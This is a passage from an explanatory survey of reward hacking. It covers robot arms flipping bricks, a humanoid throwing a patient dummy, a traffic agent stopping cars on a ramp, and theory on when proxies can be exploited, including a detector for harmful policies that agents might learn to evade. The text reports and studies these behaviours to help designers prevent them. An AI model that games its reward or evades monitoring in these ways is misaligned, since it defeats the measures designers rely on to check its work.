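- It receives a large reward at the end if it has correctly rearranged the misplaced objects and no others.
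- When one object occupies another's place, the reward favours moving the occupying object first.

The travel cost encourages short routes, but on its own it could also encourage the agent to select objects that are already in place instead of misplaced ones, because they need little or no carrying. The penalty removes this incentive and discourages unnecessary moves in general.

The team uses the same penalty to handle blocked targets. If a pillow is lying where a vase belongs, the program temporarily sets the vase's target to its current position. Selecting the vase then brings the penalty, which encourages the policy to move the pillow first. Once the pillow is gone, the program restores the vase's real target. If two objects occupy each other's targets, the program first finds a free spot where the robot can temporarily put one of them.

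As with any per-step penalty, the completion reward has to outweigh the total penalty for travel. In the tests with 30 objects, the robot's route was about 2.5 times as long as with 10. A completion reward that barely outweighs the travel penalty in a small task could therefore be too small in a large one, and a policy that can declare the job finished would then earn more reward by stopping early.

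Mirakhor and colleagues compared their policy with a simple rule that always chooses the object with the shortest trip. The two were equally efficient in number of steps, but the trained policy's routes were 13 to 20 percent shorter. A reward based on total travel distance can favor a longer trip now if it saves distance later, while the simple rule cannot make that trade.

The penalty for moving the wrong objects works because the robot has a record of where everything belongs. Penalties for other side effects are harder to specify because a designer rarely has such a complete record. Even here, the penalty covers only objects that the policy chooses to move. The study assumes that the robot drives and grasps perfectly, so there is no penalty for accidents such as the arm knocking over a vase.

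## Robots that flipped the brick and threw the patient dummy

In Habitat 2.0, the simulator moved the object into the gripper, so the training program always had a record of whether the robot was holding it. With a more realistic hand, the designer has to judge whether the robot has completed each stage from a measurement, such as an object's height or its distance from a target. Robots have repeatedly learned to change the measurement without completing the stage.

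### A brick turned upside down

An early case comes from DeepMind. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another one. An episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. With a reward for the finished stack alone, the arm learned nothing, so they added rewards for earlier stages:

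| Stage | How the program detects it | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The point between the fingertips is in a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 centimetres above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | One brick sits on the other | 1 |

They note that the brick can be 3 centimetres up only if the arm is holding it. However, some points on the brick can be that high without a grasp. At one stage, the program calculated the grasp reward from the wrong point on the brick, and the agent collected the reward by flipping the brick over.

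In Krakovna and colleagues' version, the program measured the height of the brick's bottom face while the arm was not touching the brick. Turning the brick upside down puts the bottom face on top. They suggest that a fuller specification would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. Designers easily forget these conditions because they hold automatically when a person stacks bricks.

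In Popov and colleagues' experiments, the arm also sometimes gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impractical, since the grasp reward did not depend on what came next. At other times it kept holding the brick and never stacked it, because the grasp reward stopped before the stack reward began.

The arm would have earned more by letting go of the brick than by holding on. If letting go took five steps with no reward, the arm would lose 1.25 points, but it would then earn 0.75 points more per step than before and recover the loss within two steps. A finished stack would also have earned four times as much per step as a flipped brick. In both cases the agent had probably settled for a reward that was easier to find, like the cleaning robot that covered dirt with a rug.

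The team got the arm to stack by adding rewards that rose smoothly as the gripper approached the first brick and as the held brick approached the second. They also trained the arm without stage rewards by starting episodes at random points along successful attempts by a controller that could already do the task. With only a reward for a finished stack, the arm then learned the task within a million steps, or less than an hour of practice on 16 simulated robots. The trained policies stacked the bricks from 95.5 percent of 1,000 random starting positions. This method removes the stage rewards that an agent could exploit, but it requires a person or program that can already perform the task.

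### Height without a grasp

Designers usually check that completing a stage changes the measure they chose for it. To rule out an exploit, they also have to check what else could change that measure. For example, a robot can raise a brick's bottom face by flipping the brick instead of lifting it.

Potential-based shaping does not remove this fault, because a potential based on the height of the bottom face would still guide an agent early in training toward flipping the brick.

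A common remedy is to gate the reward, so that the robot earns it only while a second condition holds. In *GOTT* (2026), a study of robot hands, the hand earns the lifting reward only while its thumb and at least one other finger press on the object with more than 0.05 newtons. The reward also stops rising at a height of 5 centimetres, so the hand gains nothing extra by throwing the object upward. *CoorDex* (2026) applies a similar condition to a humanoid that opens a fridge. Time with the door open counts toward success only while at least one fingertip presses with more than 1 newton, so the robot can't succeed by flinging the door open.

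The measure can also be the output of a neural network. Some teams now reward robots using a model that estimates from camera images whether the robot has followed an instruction. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used such a model, Robometer, to train a robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which the arm opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. When they used the simulator's record of the drawer's position as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong openings hardly changed.

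Before training, Robometer gave successful attempts an average score of 0.64 and attempts that opened the wrong drawer 0.61, while the average across all attempts was 0.32. Training tends to make an outcome more common if it scores higher than the attempts it can replace. Most early attempts achieved little, and training replaced some of them with successes and others with attempts that opened the wrong drawer. A designer who tracked only the success rate would have seen steady improvement.

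Luo and colleagues turned this into a test that a designer can run before training. The designer lets the untrained policy make a few hundred attempts, labels them, and checks whether the wrong-object attempts score above the attempts they compete with. The test was right in all nine of their studies. In a task with cubes, it identified the only one of three arrangements in which the robot would learn to stack the wrong cube. Training in that arrangement raised the share of such stacks from 20 to 69 percent.

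The researchers first tried cancelling the reward whenever another drawer moved, but successful attempts often nudged the other drawers too and lost their reward. They got better results by redrawing the final images with the other drawers back in their original positions and scoring those images with Robometer. After this change, training no longer made wrong openings more common. On a real robot arm, policies trained with the original score opened the wrong drawer in 24.2 percent of 120 trials, compared with 10.8 percent for the corrected score. The correction requires training in a simulator, where a program can put the drawers back.

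### Throwing the dummy

In *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026), the measure that went wrong was the distance to the goal. The researchers wanted a robot to lift a person out of bed and into a wheelchair, a job that often injures care workers. Their robot, AIREC, is a humanoid on a mobile base, and its policy controls 35 separate movements, 12 of them in the hands.

The robot trained in simulation on three tasks:

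- In the ball task, it has to carry a ball half a metre wide from a table into a raised box more than 2.5 metres away.
- In the near transfer, it moves a human dummy from a bed into a wheelchair close by. The dummy is 155 centimetres tall, has 15 joints and weighs between 11 and 33 kilograms.
- In the far transfer, the wheelchair is farther away and an obstacle stands in between.

The researchers built a baseline from design choices common in earlier work. The baseline agent observed its own joints and the position of its hands relative to the object. It earned reward for moving its hands to the object and for moving the object closer to its goal. The researchers trained it five times on each task, with different random numbers each time.

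In the ball task, the baseline pushed the ball toward the box with its right hand and did not lift or carry it in any of the five runs. In the near transfer, it typically threw the dummy, dropped it from one hand into the other, or lifted it by one thigh or by the head. In the five far-transfer runs, it carried the dummy upside down by the ankles once, launched it over its own head and behind itself twice, and flipped it through a full circle once. It succeeded in the remaining run.

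The dummy gets closer to the wheelchair whether the robot carries it or throws it. The reward did not favour carrying it carefully, so each run ended up with whatever method its random exploration had found.

### A reward for carrying

Miller and colleagues made three changes. The first concerned the distances between the robot's body and the object. They marked eight points on the robot's base, chest, upper arms, forearms and hands, and linked each to a point on the object. The ball has one point, at its centre, and the dummy has five, at the shoulders, thighs and waist. The links bring the robot's hands to the dummy's left shoulder and thigh, and its arms to the right shoulder and thigh, which should make the transfer more comfortable.

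The agent observes these distances and earns a reaching reward, which is the average over the eight links of

1 − tanh((dᵢ − b) / k).

Here dᵢ is the length of link i, and b allows for the size of the object, such as the radius of the ball. tanh is 0 when its input is 0 and approaches 1 as its input grows. The researchers choose k so that the reward is 0.05 at the robot's starting distance. By this formula, the reward rises to 0.28 when the robot has covered half the distance, 0.57 at three quarters and 1 at the surface of the object.

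In the ball task, this change alone led the robot to put both arms around the ball and lift it. The robot then threw it.

The second change is a gate on the reward for transport. The program multiplies this reward by

σ = 1 / (1 + e^((d − d₀) / w)),

where d is the longest of a chosen set of links, d₀ is a threshold and w sets how sharply the gate closes. For the ball, the set includes all eight links and d₀ is 50 centimetres. For the dummy, it includes the robot's hands and forearms, and d₀ is 30 centimetres. If w were 5 centimetres, for example, the robot would keep these shares of the transport reward:

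| Longest link to the dummy | Share of the transport reward |
|---|---|
| 20 cm | 88% |
| 30 cm | 50% |
| 40 cm | 12% |
| 60 cm | 0.2% |

A robot that throws the dummy therefore earns almost nothing for the flight. Carrying it by the ankles doesn't work either, because a hand at the ankles is too far from the shoulder or thigh it is linked to. The gate is smooth rather than a strict cutoff so that a robot slightly too far away still earns a little more by moving closer.

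The gate depends on closeness rather than contact because the robot can't touch the centre of the ball. A robot could therefore satisfy it in unintended ways, such as by dragging the object along with its arms around it. In the ball task, the robot trained with the gate instead held on to the ball and carried it toward the box, but straight into the box's side.

The third change addresses this by rewarding the robot for moving the object along a suggested path. The researchers draw a curve from the start to the goal, up and over any obstacle, and place waypoints along it that the object has to reach in order. The path reward is

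R_path = R_tracking + λ · R_progress.

R_tracking uses the same tanh formula and rises as the object's points approach their next waypoints. R_progress is the share of these points within a set tolerance of their next waypoint. The ball's path has 10 waypoints with a tolerance of 50 centimetres, and the dummy's has 100 with a tolerance of 25 centimetres. The weight λ makes the progress rewards total about three times the tracking rewards.

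A tracking reward could lead the robot to hover near a waypoint, like the cup robot that held its cup just off the shelf. But hovering just outside a waypoint earns very little, because R_tracking is only 0.05 at the edge of the tolerance.

With all three changes, the robot lifted the ball over the edge and into the box. In both transfers, it carried the dummy nearly the same way in all five runs. It did not have to follow the path exactly. In the near transfer, the robot moved the dummy along the whole path after about 5 million steps of training, then gradually departed from it as it found other routes that also succeeded. The reaching and path rewards made up only about 5 to 10 percent of the total return.

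Random disturbances improved the robot's grip, even though it received no reward for holding tightly. When the researchers pushed the dummy with forces of 300 to 500 newtons at random moments during training, the robot learned to wrap its left hand over the dummy's shoulder and hold it closer to its chest.

The ball task gives the best evidence for each change because the researchers added them one at a time. For the transfers, they compared all three changes with none, so the results don't show how much the gate contributed. The baseline also observed fewer distances than the full method. The researchers built the baseline themselves because they knew of no published method that learns such a task by reinforcement learning alone. An expert might get better results from a simple distance reward with a few added penalties.

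*Humanoid Horizon* provides a cleaner test of a different gate. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Horizon*, trained a simulated humanoid to carry several large objects to their places, one after another. If the robot knocks the object it has just placed out of position, it earns nothing for the rest of the episode. The table shows how often all the objects ended up in place:

| Test | With the gate | Without the gate |
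|---|---|---|
| Two objects, training scenes | 80.4% | 69.6% |
| Two objects, new scenes | 78.0% | 66.4% |
| Five objects | 60.2% | 38.9% |

The gate helped most in the longest task, where the robot has the most opportunities to undo its own work. The whole-chore reward in Habitat 2.0 had no such protection. But cancelling the reward deters the robot only if its total would otherwise have been positive. In a task with a large penalty for each step, a robot heading for a negative total could improve its score by knocking the object over.

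### Racing to the wheelchair and pushing the dummy aside

The path brings the dummy only roughly into place, so Miller and colleagues added a reward for precise placement. At first, the robot received this reward at every step, and the reward was larger the closer the dummy's points were to their goals. The robot therefore rushed to the wheelchair to collect the reward for longer, and it placed the dummy less precisely.

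Suppose an episode lasts 300 steps. A robot that places the dummy at step 150 with a score of 0.6 earns 0.6 × 150 = 90 points. If it takes until step 210 and reaches a score of 0.9, it earns only 0.9 × 90 = 81.

The researchers therefore rewarded the change in the score:

r_t = u_t − u_(t−1).

These rewards add up to the final score minus the starting score, so the careful robot now earns about 0.9 points and the hurried one about 0.6. Unlike potential-based shaping, the formula keeps the final score in the total, because the researchers want precision to affect the best policy.

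The sum above leaves out discounting, but the team trained with γ = 0.99. With discounting, the careful robot's 0.9 points are worth less the longer it waits for them, so it comes out ahead only if the extra care takes no more than 40 steps, or 1.3 seconds. Under the original reward, the limit would have been just under 30 steps, so the repair weakens the incentive to hurry but does not remove it. The repair also limits the total precision reward to 1 point before weighting, where it could previously reach well over 100. The one-time bonus for putting all the dummy's points in place therefore counts for relatively more, which may also have helped.

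The other exploit came after the robot had placed the dummy. The robot could earn a reward for returning its head, arms and torso to a resting posture even if it pushed the dummy aside as it withdrew. The researchers added a second gate with the same formula, in which d is the largest distance between a point on the dummy and its goal. If the robot pushes the dummy out of place, it loses most of the reward for resting.

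As printed, this reward adds up the resting score at every step instead of the change in that score. If the team trained the robot this way, placing the dummy sooner would give it more steps of reward at rest, so it would again have a reason to hurry. Rewarding the change in the score only while the dummy is in place could open a different loophole. The robot would lose nothing for stretching out its arms while the dummy was out of place, but would earn reward for withdrawing them once the dummy was back, much like the bicycle that earned points on only half of each lap. In an episode of 10 or 15 seconds, it would have little time to exploit this.

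Miller and colleagues do not report how often either exploit occurred or how well the fixes worked.

### From the simulated ward to a real one

Some policies also exploited the fact that the simulated wheelchair could not move, pressing hard against it while placing the dummy. A real wheelchair would have tipped over. The team enlarged the invisible shape that the simulator uses to detect collisions with the wheelchair, and the real robot then stayed clear of the wheelchair. Krakovna and colleagues trace exploits of this kind to a designer's false assumptions about the physics, which often go unnoticed because nobody wrote them down.

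They also had to stop the robot from leaning into unstable postures to finish sooner. The real AIREC shuts down if its balance point leaves a square 12 centimetres wide. The simulation now ends the episode and deducts 1,000 points when this happens.

For the physical demonstration, the team used a 15-kilogram medical training mannequin with its wrists and knees loosely wrapped together. AIREC lifted it from a hospital bed, carried it to a wheelchair, set it down and withdrew without human help, with the wheelchair in each of two positions. But the robot was replaying movements recorded in the simulation, at a third of the original speed, and did not react to the mannequin. The same recording succeeded only some of the time, and the team gives no success rate. The demonstration shows that the movements are physically possible, but not that the trained policy could handle a real patient who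 slips or moves.

To use the method for another task, a designer has to choose new keypoints, links, gates, tolerances and a path by hand. Miller and colleagues consider this less work than recording human demonstrations for every new object and room. When they tried to record a demonstration, they failed because the mannequin slipped faster than an expert operator could react. Lifting an adult would also take stronger motors. To hold a 50-kilogram person half a metre in front of it, the robot would need about 375 newton-metres from each shoulder motor, but AIREC's current motors are rated for 220.

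## Traffic control under a wrong reward, and the mathematics of proxies

In most of the cases so far, researchers found an exploit by accident and then explained it. For *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately wrote nine flawed rewards and studied how agents of different strength responded to them. Stronger agents often earned more of the flawed, or proxy, reward and less of the true reward, a formula for what the designer wants. Theorems from the same period help explain why this happens and when a proxy is safe to optimise.

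### Nine wrong rewards in four simulators

In the traffic simulator, an agent controls the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among many others that follow a standard model of human driving. In the epidemic simulator, which uses data from Austin, Texas, the agent decides each day whether to tighten, loosen or keep social distancing rules. In the insulin simulator, the agent sets a type 1 diabetes patient's dose every five minutes. The fourth environment is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots at enemies.

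Pan and colleagues sort the faults in their proxies into three kinds:

- Wrong weights: the proxy includes the right considerations but gives one of them too little weight.
- Wrong concept: the proxy measures something else in place of the goal, such as average speed instead of commute time.
- Wrong scope: the proxy covers too small an area. A city that monitors speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

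They trained agents with larger and larger neural networks on each proxy and tracked the true reward:

| Simulator | Proxy | Fault | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
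| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | Weights | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Concept | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of treatment cost | Concept | Yes | No |

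### The car that stops on the ramp

In one traffic task, cars join a highway from an on-ramp. The designer wants short commutes but rewards the agent for the average speed of all cars. Agents with small networks merged onto the highway and slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer had to brake for merging cars, but the people in the stopped cars never arrived.

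Suppose 20 cars are driving on a highway at 30 metres per second and another car is on the ramp. If it merges, all 21 cars drive at 25. If it stops on the ramp, the average speed is 20 × 30 / 21 = 28.6, so the agent gets a higher reward. Over 3 kilometres, the average trip takes 120 seconds if the car merges. If the car is still on the ramp when the simulation ends after 1,000 seconds, the average is (20 × 100 + 1,000) / 21 = 143 seconds, and a longer simulation would raise it further.

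A stopped car lowers the average speed by the same amount no matter how long it stays stopped, but its travel time keeps growing. The exploit also works only if there are few ramp cars. With these numbers, the agent gains by stopping up to three cars, but not four.

In the other simulators, it's less obvious that the agent did something wrong. The larger networks in the epidemic simulator tightened restrictions early, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because strict rules without visible illness may cause unrest. The larger networks in the insulin simulator lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which raised the overall cost of treatment. Many patients would prefer that policy, and it counts as a failure only because cost was chosen as the true objective.

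In Riverraid, the penalty for shooting did little harm. Better agents shot less but survived longer, and they collected points for passing checkpoints. But some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

### Stronger agents and sudden drops

The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulator. As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of these, it fell suddenly at a certain size, when the agent switched to a different behaviour, such as stopping on the ramp. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. A designer who tested only small networks and extended the trend would have missed the drop.

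They also varied capability in other ways. In Riverraid, when the proxy reward put too little weight on smooth movement, longer training first raised both the proxy and true rewards, then lowered the true one. Larger networks had done no harm with this proxy. When the traffic agent could choose its acceleration more finely, its true reward fell while its proxy reward stayed about the same. More testing for infections gave the epidemic agent better information but slightly lowered its true reward.

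Pan and colleagues show the size of the drops only in graphs, but Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give figures for agents trained in the same simulators. An agent trained only for average speed lost about 25 times as many points on commute time as cars that drove like people. In the epidemic simulator, an agent whose training reward left out the political cost lost 2.4 times as many points as a reference policy. These figures measure how bad the final policy was rather than the drop from one network size to the next.

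### Spotting a harmful policy

A city may be unable to measure everyone's commute, so Pan and colleagues tested whether a program could recognise a harmful policy from its actions. The program was given a trusted policy, which people had checked and found acceptable. As the unknown policy ran, the program compared the probabilities that the two policies gave to each action. A large difference suggested that the unknown policy was harmful.

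The table shows how often a harmful policy received a higher warning score than an acceptable one. Guessing would give 50 percent. One detector averaged the differences over an episode, and the other used the range between the largest and smallest.

| Task | Average difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, wrong scope | 74.6% | 57.1% |
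| Merging, wrong concept | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, wrong concept | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Neither detector worked well on every task. For the cars that stopped on the ramp, the average difference was hardly better than guessing. The tests were also small. The first row compares seven harmful policies with three acceptable ones, so ranking one pair differently would change the score by almost 5 points. Pan and colleagues caution that an agent trained to avoid such warnings may learn to evade the detector.

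### A cleaning robot that skips a room

It would be safer to choose a proxy that cannot mislead the agent in the first place. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when such a proxy exists. They call two rewards hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the average returns under the two rewards. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and a change that raises the proxy return can never lower the true return.

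Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its policy is a fixed list of rooms, and its return is the sum of those rooms' values.

| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | The kitchen is worth no more than either of the other rooms |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic scores higher than the bedroom and kitchen together, but is worth less |
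| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The attic and bedroom score higher than the kitchen, but are worth less |

Roughly, the designer may leave details out of the proxy if all of them together matter no more than any one detail that remains.

An unhackable proxy may still lead to a poor result, as in the first row, where the robot has no reason to clean the kitchen. A hackable proxy can be harmless. In the last row, a robot with enough time would clean all three rooms, which is best under both rewards. The proxy leads to a worse choice only if the robot has to choose between rooms, for instance because it has time for either the kitchen or the other two, but not all three.

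### Why random choices break the guarantee

The first proxy in the table is no longer safe if the robot can choose rooms at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else, so it earns 0.6 points on average under both rewards. Another policy cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen, so it averages 0.5 points under the proxy and 1.5 under the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

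Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Their argument uses visit counts, the expected number of times a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's return is the sum of each visit count times the reward for that state and action, so return is linear in the visit counts for any reward.

If the agent can adjust its action probabilities freely, it can change its visit counts slightly in any direction the environment permits. Return is a linear function of these counts, so some small change will raise the return under one reward and lower it under the other, unless one reward gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies identically. The two rewards rank the policies before and after such a change in opposite orders.

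Potential-based shaping belongs to the second kind, because it shifts every policy's return by the same amount. But a reward that ranks all policies correctly is hardly a proxy. Skalse and colleagues show that considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not help, since every action probability can still be adjusted slightly within these sets.

For a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic ones, they prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects this result by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line. It also proves the impossibility result more generally, covering errors in the agent's model of its environment as well as in the reward.

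### From a possible reversal to real harm

The impossibility result covers every pair of policies, including pairs that training would never produce. It also counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return. Skalse and colleagues note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, yet a policy that did so would make the dishwashing reward hackable. Pan's results fit this caution, since four of the nine proxies did no harm as the networks grew.

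The definition also treats a tiny reversal like a catastrophic one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore adds a tolerance ε, so that a reversal counts only if the two policies differ by more than ε under both models of the environment. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the models' predictions for any single step differ by at most δ, no such reversal can occur as long as

1 / (1 − γ) ≤ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

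Here δ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to the same set of next states. The left side is roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the limit is 11 steps, or a discount factor of about 0.91. A model ten times as accurate raises the limit only to about 33 steps. Small errors in a simulator, such as the care robot's immovable wheelchair, can therefore matter a great deal in long tasks.

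A similar limit applies to rewards. If the proxy and the true reward never differ by more than c points per step, any policy's discounted returns under the two differ by at most c / (1 − γ). When the two rewards rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, the gap between the policies therefore cannot exceed that amount under both rewards. With c = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 1 point. But Laidlaw and colleagues find that in realistic cases the two rewards can differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states, as they do for a car that never leaves the ramp.

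### Why the true reward rises before it falls

A measure becomes less useful once people treat it as a target, a general pattern that economists call Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains how this can happen during training.

Suppose a household robot has 10 hours a week for chores. An hour of tidying is worth 2 points to its owner and an hour of dusting is worth 1, but the proxy gives 1 point for an hour of tidying and 3 for an hour of dusting. The robot starts out idle, and training always makes the small change that raises the proxy return fastest. At first, training adds three minutes of dusting for every minute of tidying.

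| Stage of training | Tidying | Dusting | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 hours | 0 hours | 0 | 0 |
| All 10 hours in use | 2.5 hours | 7.5 hours | 25 | 12.5 |
| End | 0 hours | 10 hours | 30 | 10 |

While the robot has free time, doing more of both chores raises both returns. Once it has none left, it can dust more only by tidying less, so the proxy return keeps rising while the true return falls.

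In a larger task, the possible visit counts form a solid with flat faces. The proxy reward and the true reward each point in a direction, and if the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, both returns rise at first. When training reaches a face, it has to turn and continue along that face. The more often it turns, the greater the risk that the true return starts to fall.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this on random tasks and small grid worlds, using proxies that mixed the true reward with another random reward. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. This share depends on how they generated the tasks, so a designer can't use it to estimate how likely the problem is in a real task.

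Their remedy is to stop training before the fall. The designer first estimates θ, the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the proxy return gained per unit of change in visit counts drops below the length of the proxy's reward vector times sin θ. (The pseudocode printed with the rule has this comparison the wrong way round.)

For the household robot, the hours spent on each chore can serve as coordinates. The proxy has length √(1² + 3²) = 3.16, and its angle to the true reward is 45 degrees, so the threshold is 3.16 × 0.71 = 2.24. The proxy return rises by 3.16 per unit of distance in the first stage but by only 1.41 in the second, which is below the threshold, so training stops at 12.5 true points. If a designer estimated the angle at 20 degrees, the threshold would be 1.08 and training would continue to the end.

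The rule can also stop training too early. If tidying were really worth 1 point and dusting 2, more training would raise the true return from 17.5 to 20, but a designer who allowed for 45 degrees would stop at 17.5. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall, but it sacrificed between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. It therefore suits tasks where a bad outcome is much worse than a mediocre one.

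The proxy return alone does not show when to stop optimising. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that the true reward may start falling before the proxy levels off, and recommends separate evidence of quality that the agent cannot optimise. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies the same problem when a program samples several answers and picks the highest-scoring one. Its formula for the best number of samples uses the true reward.

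### Proxies that work only for familiar behaviour

An agent can game a proxy that is closely related to the goal. Pan and colleagues found strong positive correlations between the proxy and the true reward in most of their tasks, even for agents that gamed the proxy. The exception was the merging task with average speed as the proxy, where the correlation was negative.

Laidlaw and colleagues found a clear positive correlation between speed and short commutes when all cars drove like people. The two results can both be right, because a correlation depends on whose behaviour is measured. Designers usually choose a proxy with ordinary behaviour in mind. Human drivers almost never stop permanently on a ramp, so a high average speed among them is a sign of good traffic.

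This idea leads to a looser definition than Skalse and colleagues use. A proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that a chosen reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if an agent trained on this proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. A mediocre agent that still outperforms the reference policy is not hacking by this definition, so a weak reference policy makes the test easy to pass.

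Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the change in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Both gains are measured relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of the respective reward under that policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the agent's visits to states and actions differ from the reference policy's.

With r = 0.8, the square root is 0.6 × √χ². Suppose the agent does only things that make up half of the reference policy's behaviour, in the same proportions. Then χ² is 1, and the true reward is certain to rise if the proxy gain exceeds 0.6 standard deviations. If those things make up only a thousandth of the reference policy's behaviour, χ² is 999 and the proxy gain has to exceed about 19 standard deviations. A car that stops permanently on the ramp is closer to the second case.

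The formula suggests subtracting a penalty for unusual visits from the proxy reward. Designers of language models already use a related penalty, but it compares the probabilities of actions instead of visits, so it can miss harm that builds up over many steps. In the insulin simulator, each slightly lower dose looks almost normal, but together the doses push the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

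The table compares the true reward after different kinds of training. The insulin task reverses Pan's version, so patient health is the true objective and the proxy puts too much weight on cost. In the tomato task, one of DeepMind's gridworlds, a robot should water plants, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants look watered to it. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

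| Policy | Traffic | Epidemic | Insulin | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The penalty on visits prevented reward hacking in all four tasks. In the traffic and insulin tasks, it achieved about 85 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the epidemic task, it achieved only 11 percent, perhaps because a much better policy would have to behave very differently from the reference.

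These results are somewhat optimistic, because the table uses the best penalty weight for each method, and finding it required the true reward. The formula suggests a weight, but the designer would have to know r to use it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains the agent for the worst reward consistent with an assumed correlation. In its experiments, this gave better worst-case returns than the original method. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects the proxy itself and proves that the repaired proxy is not hackable in Laidlaw's sense.

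### Rare errors and stronger search

A simple calculation shows why a stronger agent might suddenly do worse. Suppose ordinary policies earn at most 10 points of proxy reward, but one in a million triggers a bug worth 1,000. An agent that tries 100 random policies has a 0.01 percent chance of finding the bug, while one that tries ten million will almost certainly find it and prefer that policy to all others. Real training does not search at random, but a rare, large error in the proxy can stay hidden in the same way.

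*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises a more general result of this kind. The effect of selecting for very high proxy scores depends on how common extreme errors in the proxy are compared with extreme values of the goal. As extreme errors become more common, this selection first stops being useful and then becomes harmful. A designer who checks the proxy's average error could therefore miss the extreme errors, which matter most when the agent is strong.

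*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises an imperfect proxy causes a catastrophe, unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also proves that, under certain conditions, some proxy with only modest information about the true reward improves on the present situation if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. Neither theorem gives the level of capability at which a particular traffic controller or robot would become dangerous.

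*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) uses economics to reach a similar conclusion. Economists showed in the 1990s that workers with several duties shift their effort toward the ones their employer can measure. The study argues that AI agents will do the same whenever the evaluation covers fewer aspects of the work than the designer cares about. If so, nearly every realistic task would involve some distortion, but Pan's harmless proxies show that it may be too small to matter.

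### Tasks that no reward can express

All these results assume that a correct reward exists and the designer has failed to write it down. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that for some tasks, no reward based only on the current state and action is correct.

Suppose a robot alternates between two rooms, whatever it does, and in each room it can leave the lamp on or off. The owner wants exactly one lamp on and doesn't mind which. The robot's state records only the room it is in. Its return is then the sum of what it earns in each room, so

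J(on, off) + J(off, on) = J(on, on) + J(off, off).

If the two acceptable policies on the left both earn the highest possible return, the two on the right must too. So any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes it optimal to leave both lamps on, or both off.

Abel and colleagues give the simpler example of a robot on a grid that may pick any direction but should then keep moving in it. If the state contains only the robot's position, no reward can make all the policies that do this optimal and no others.

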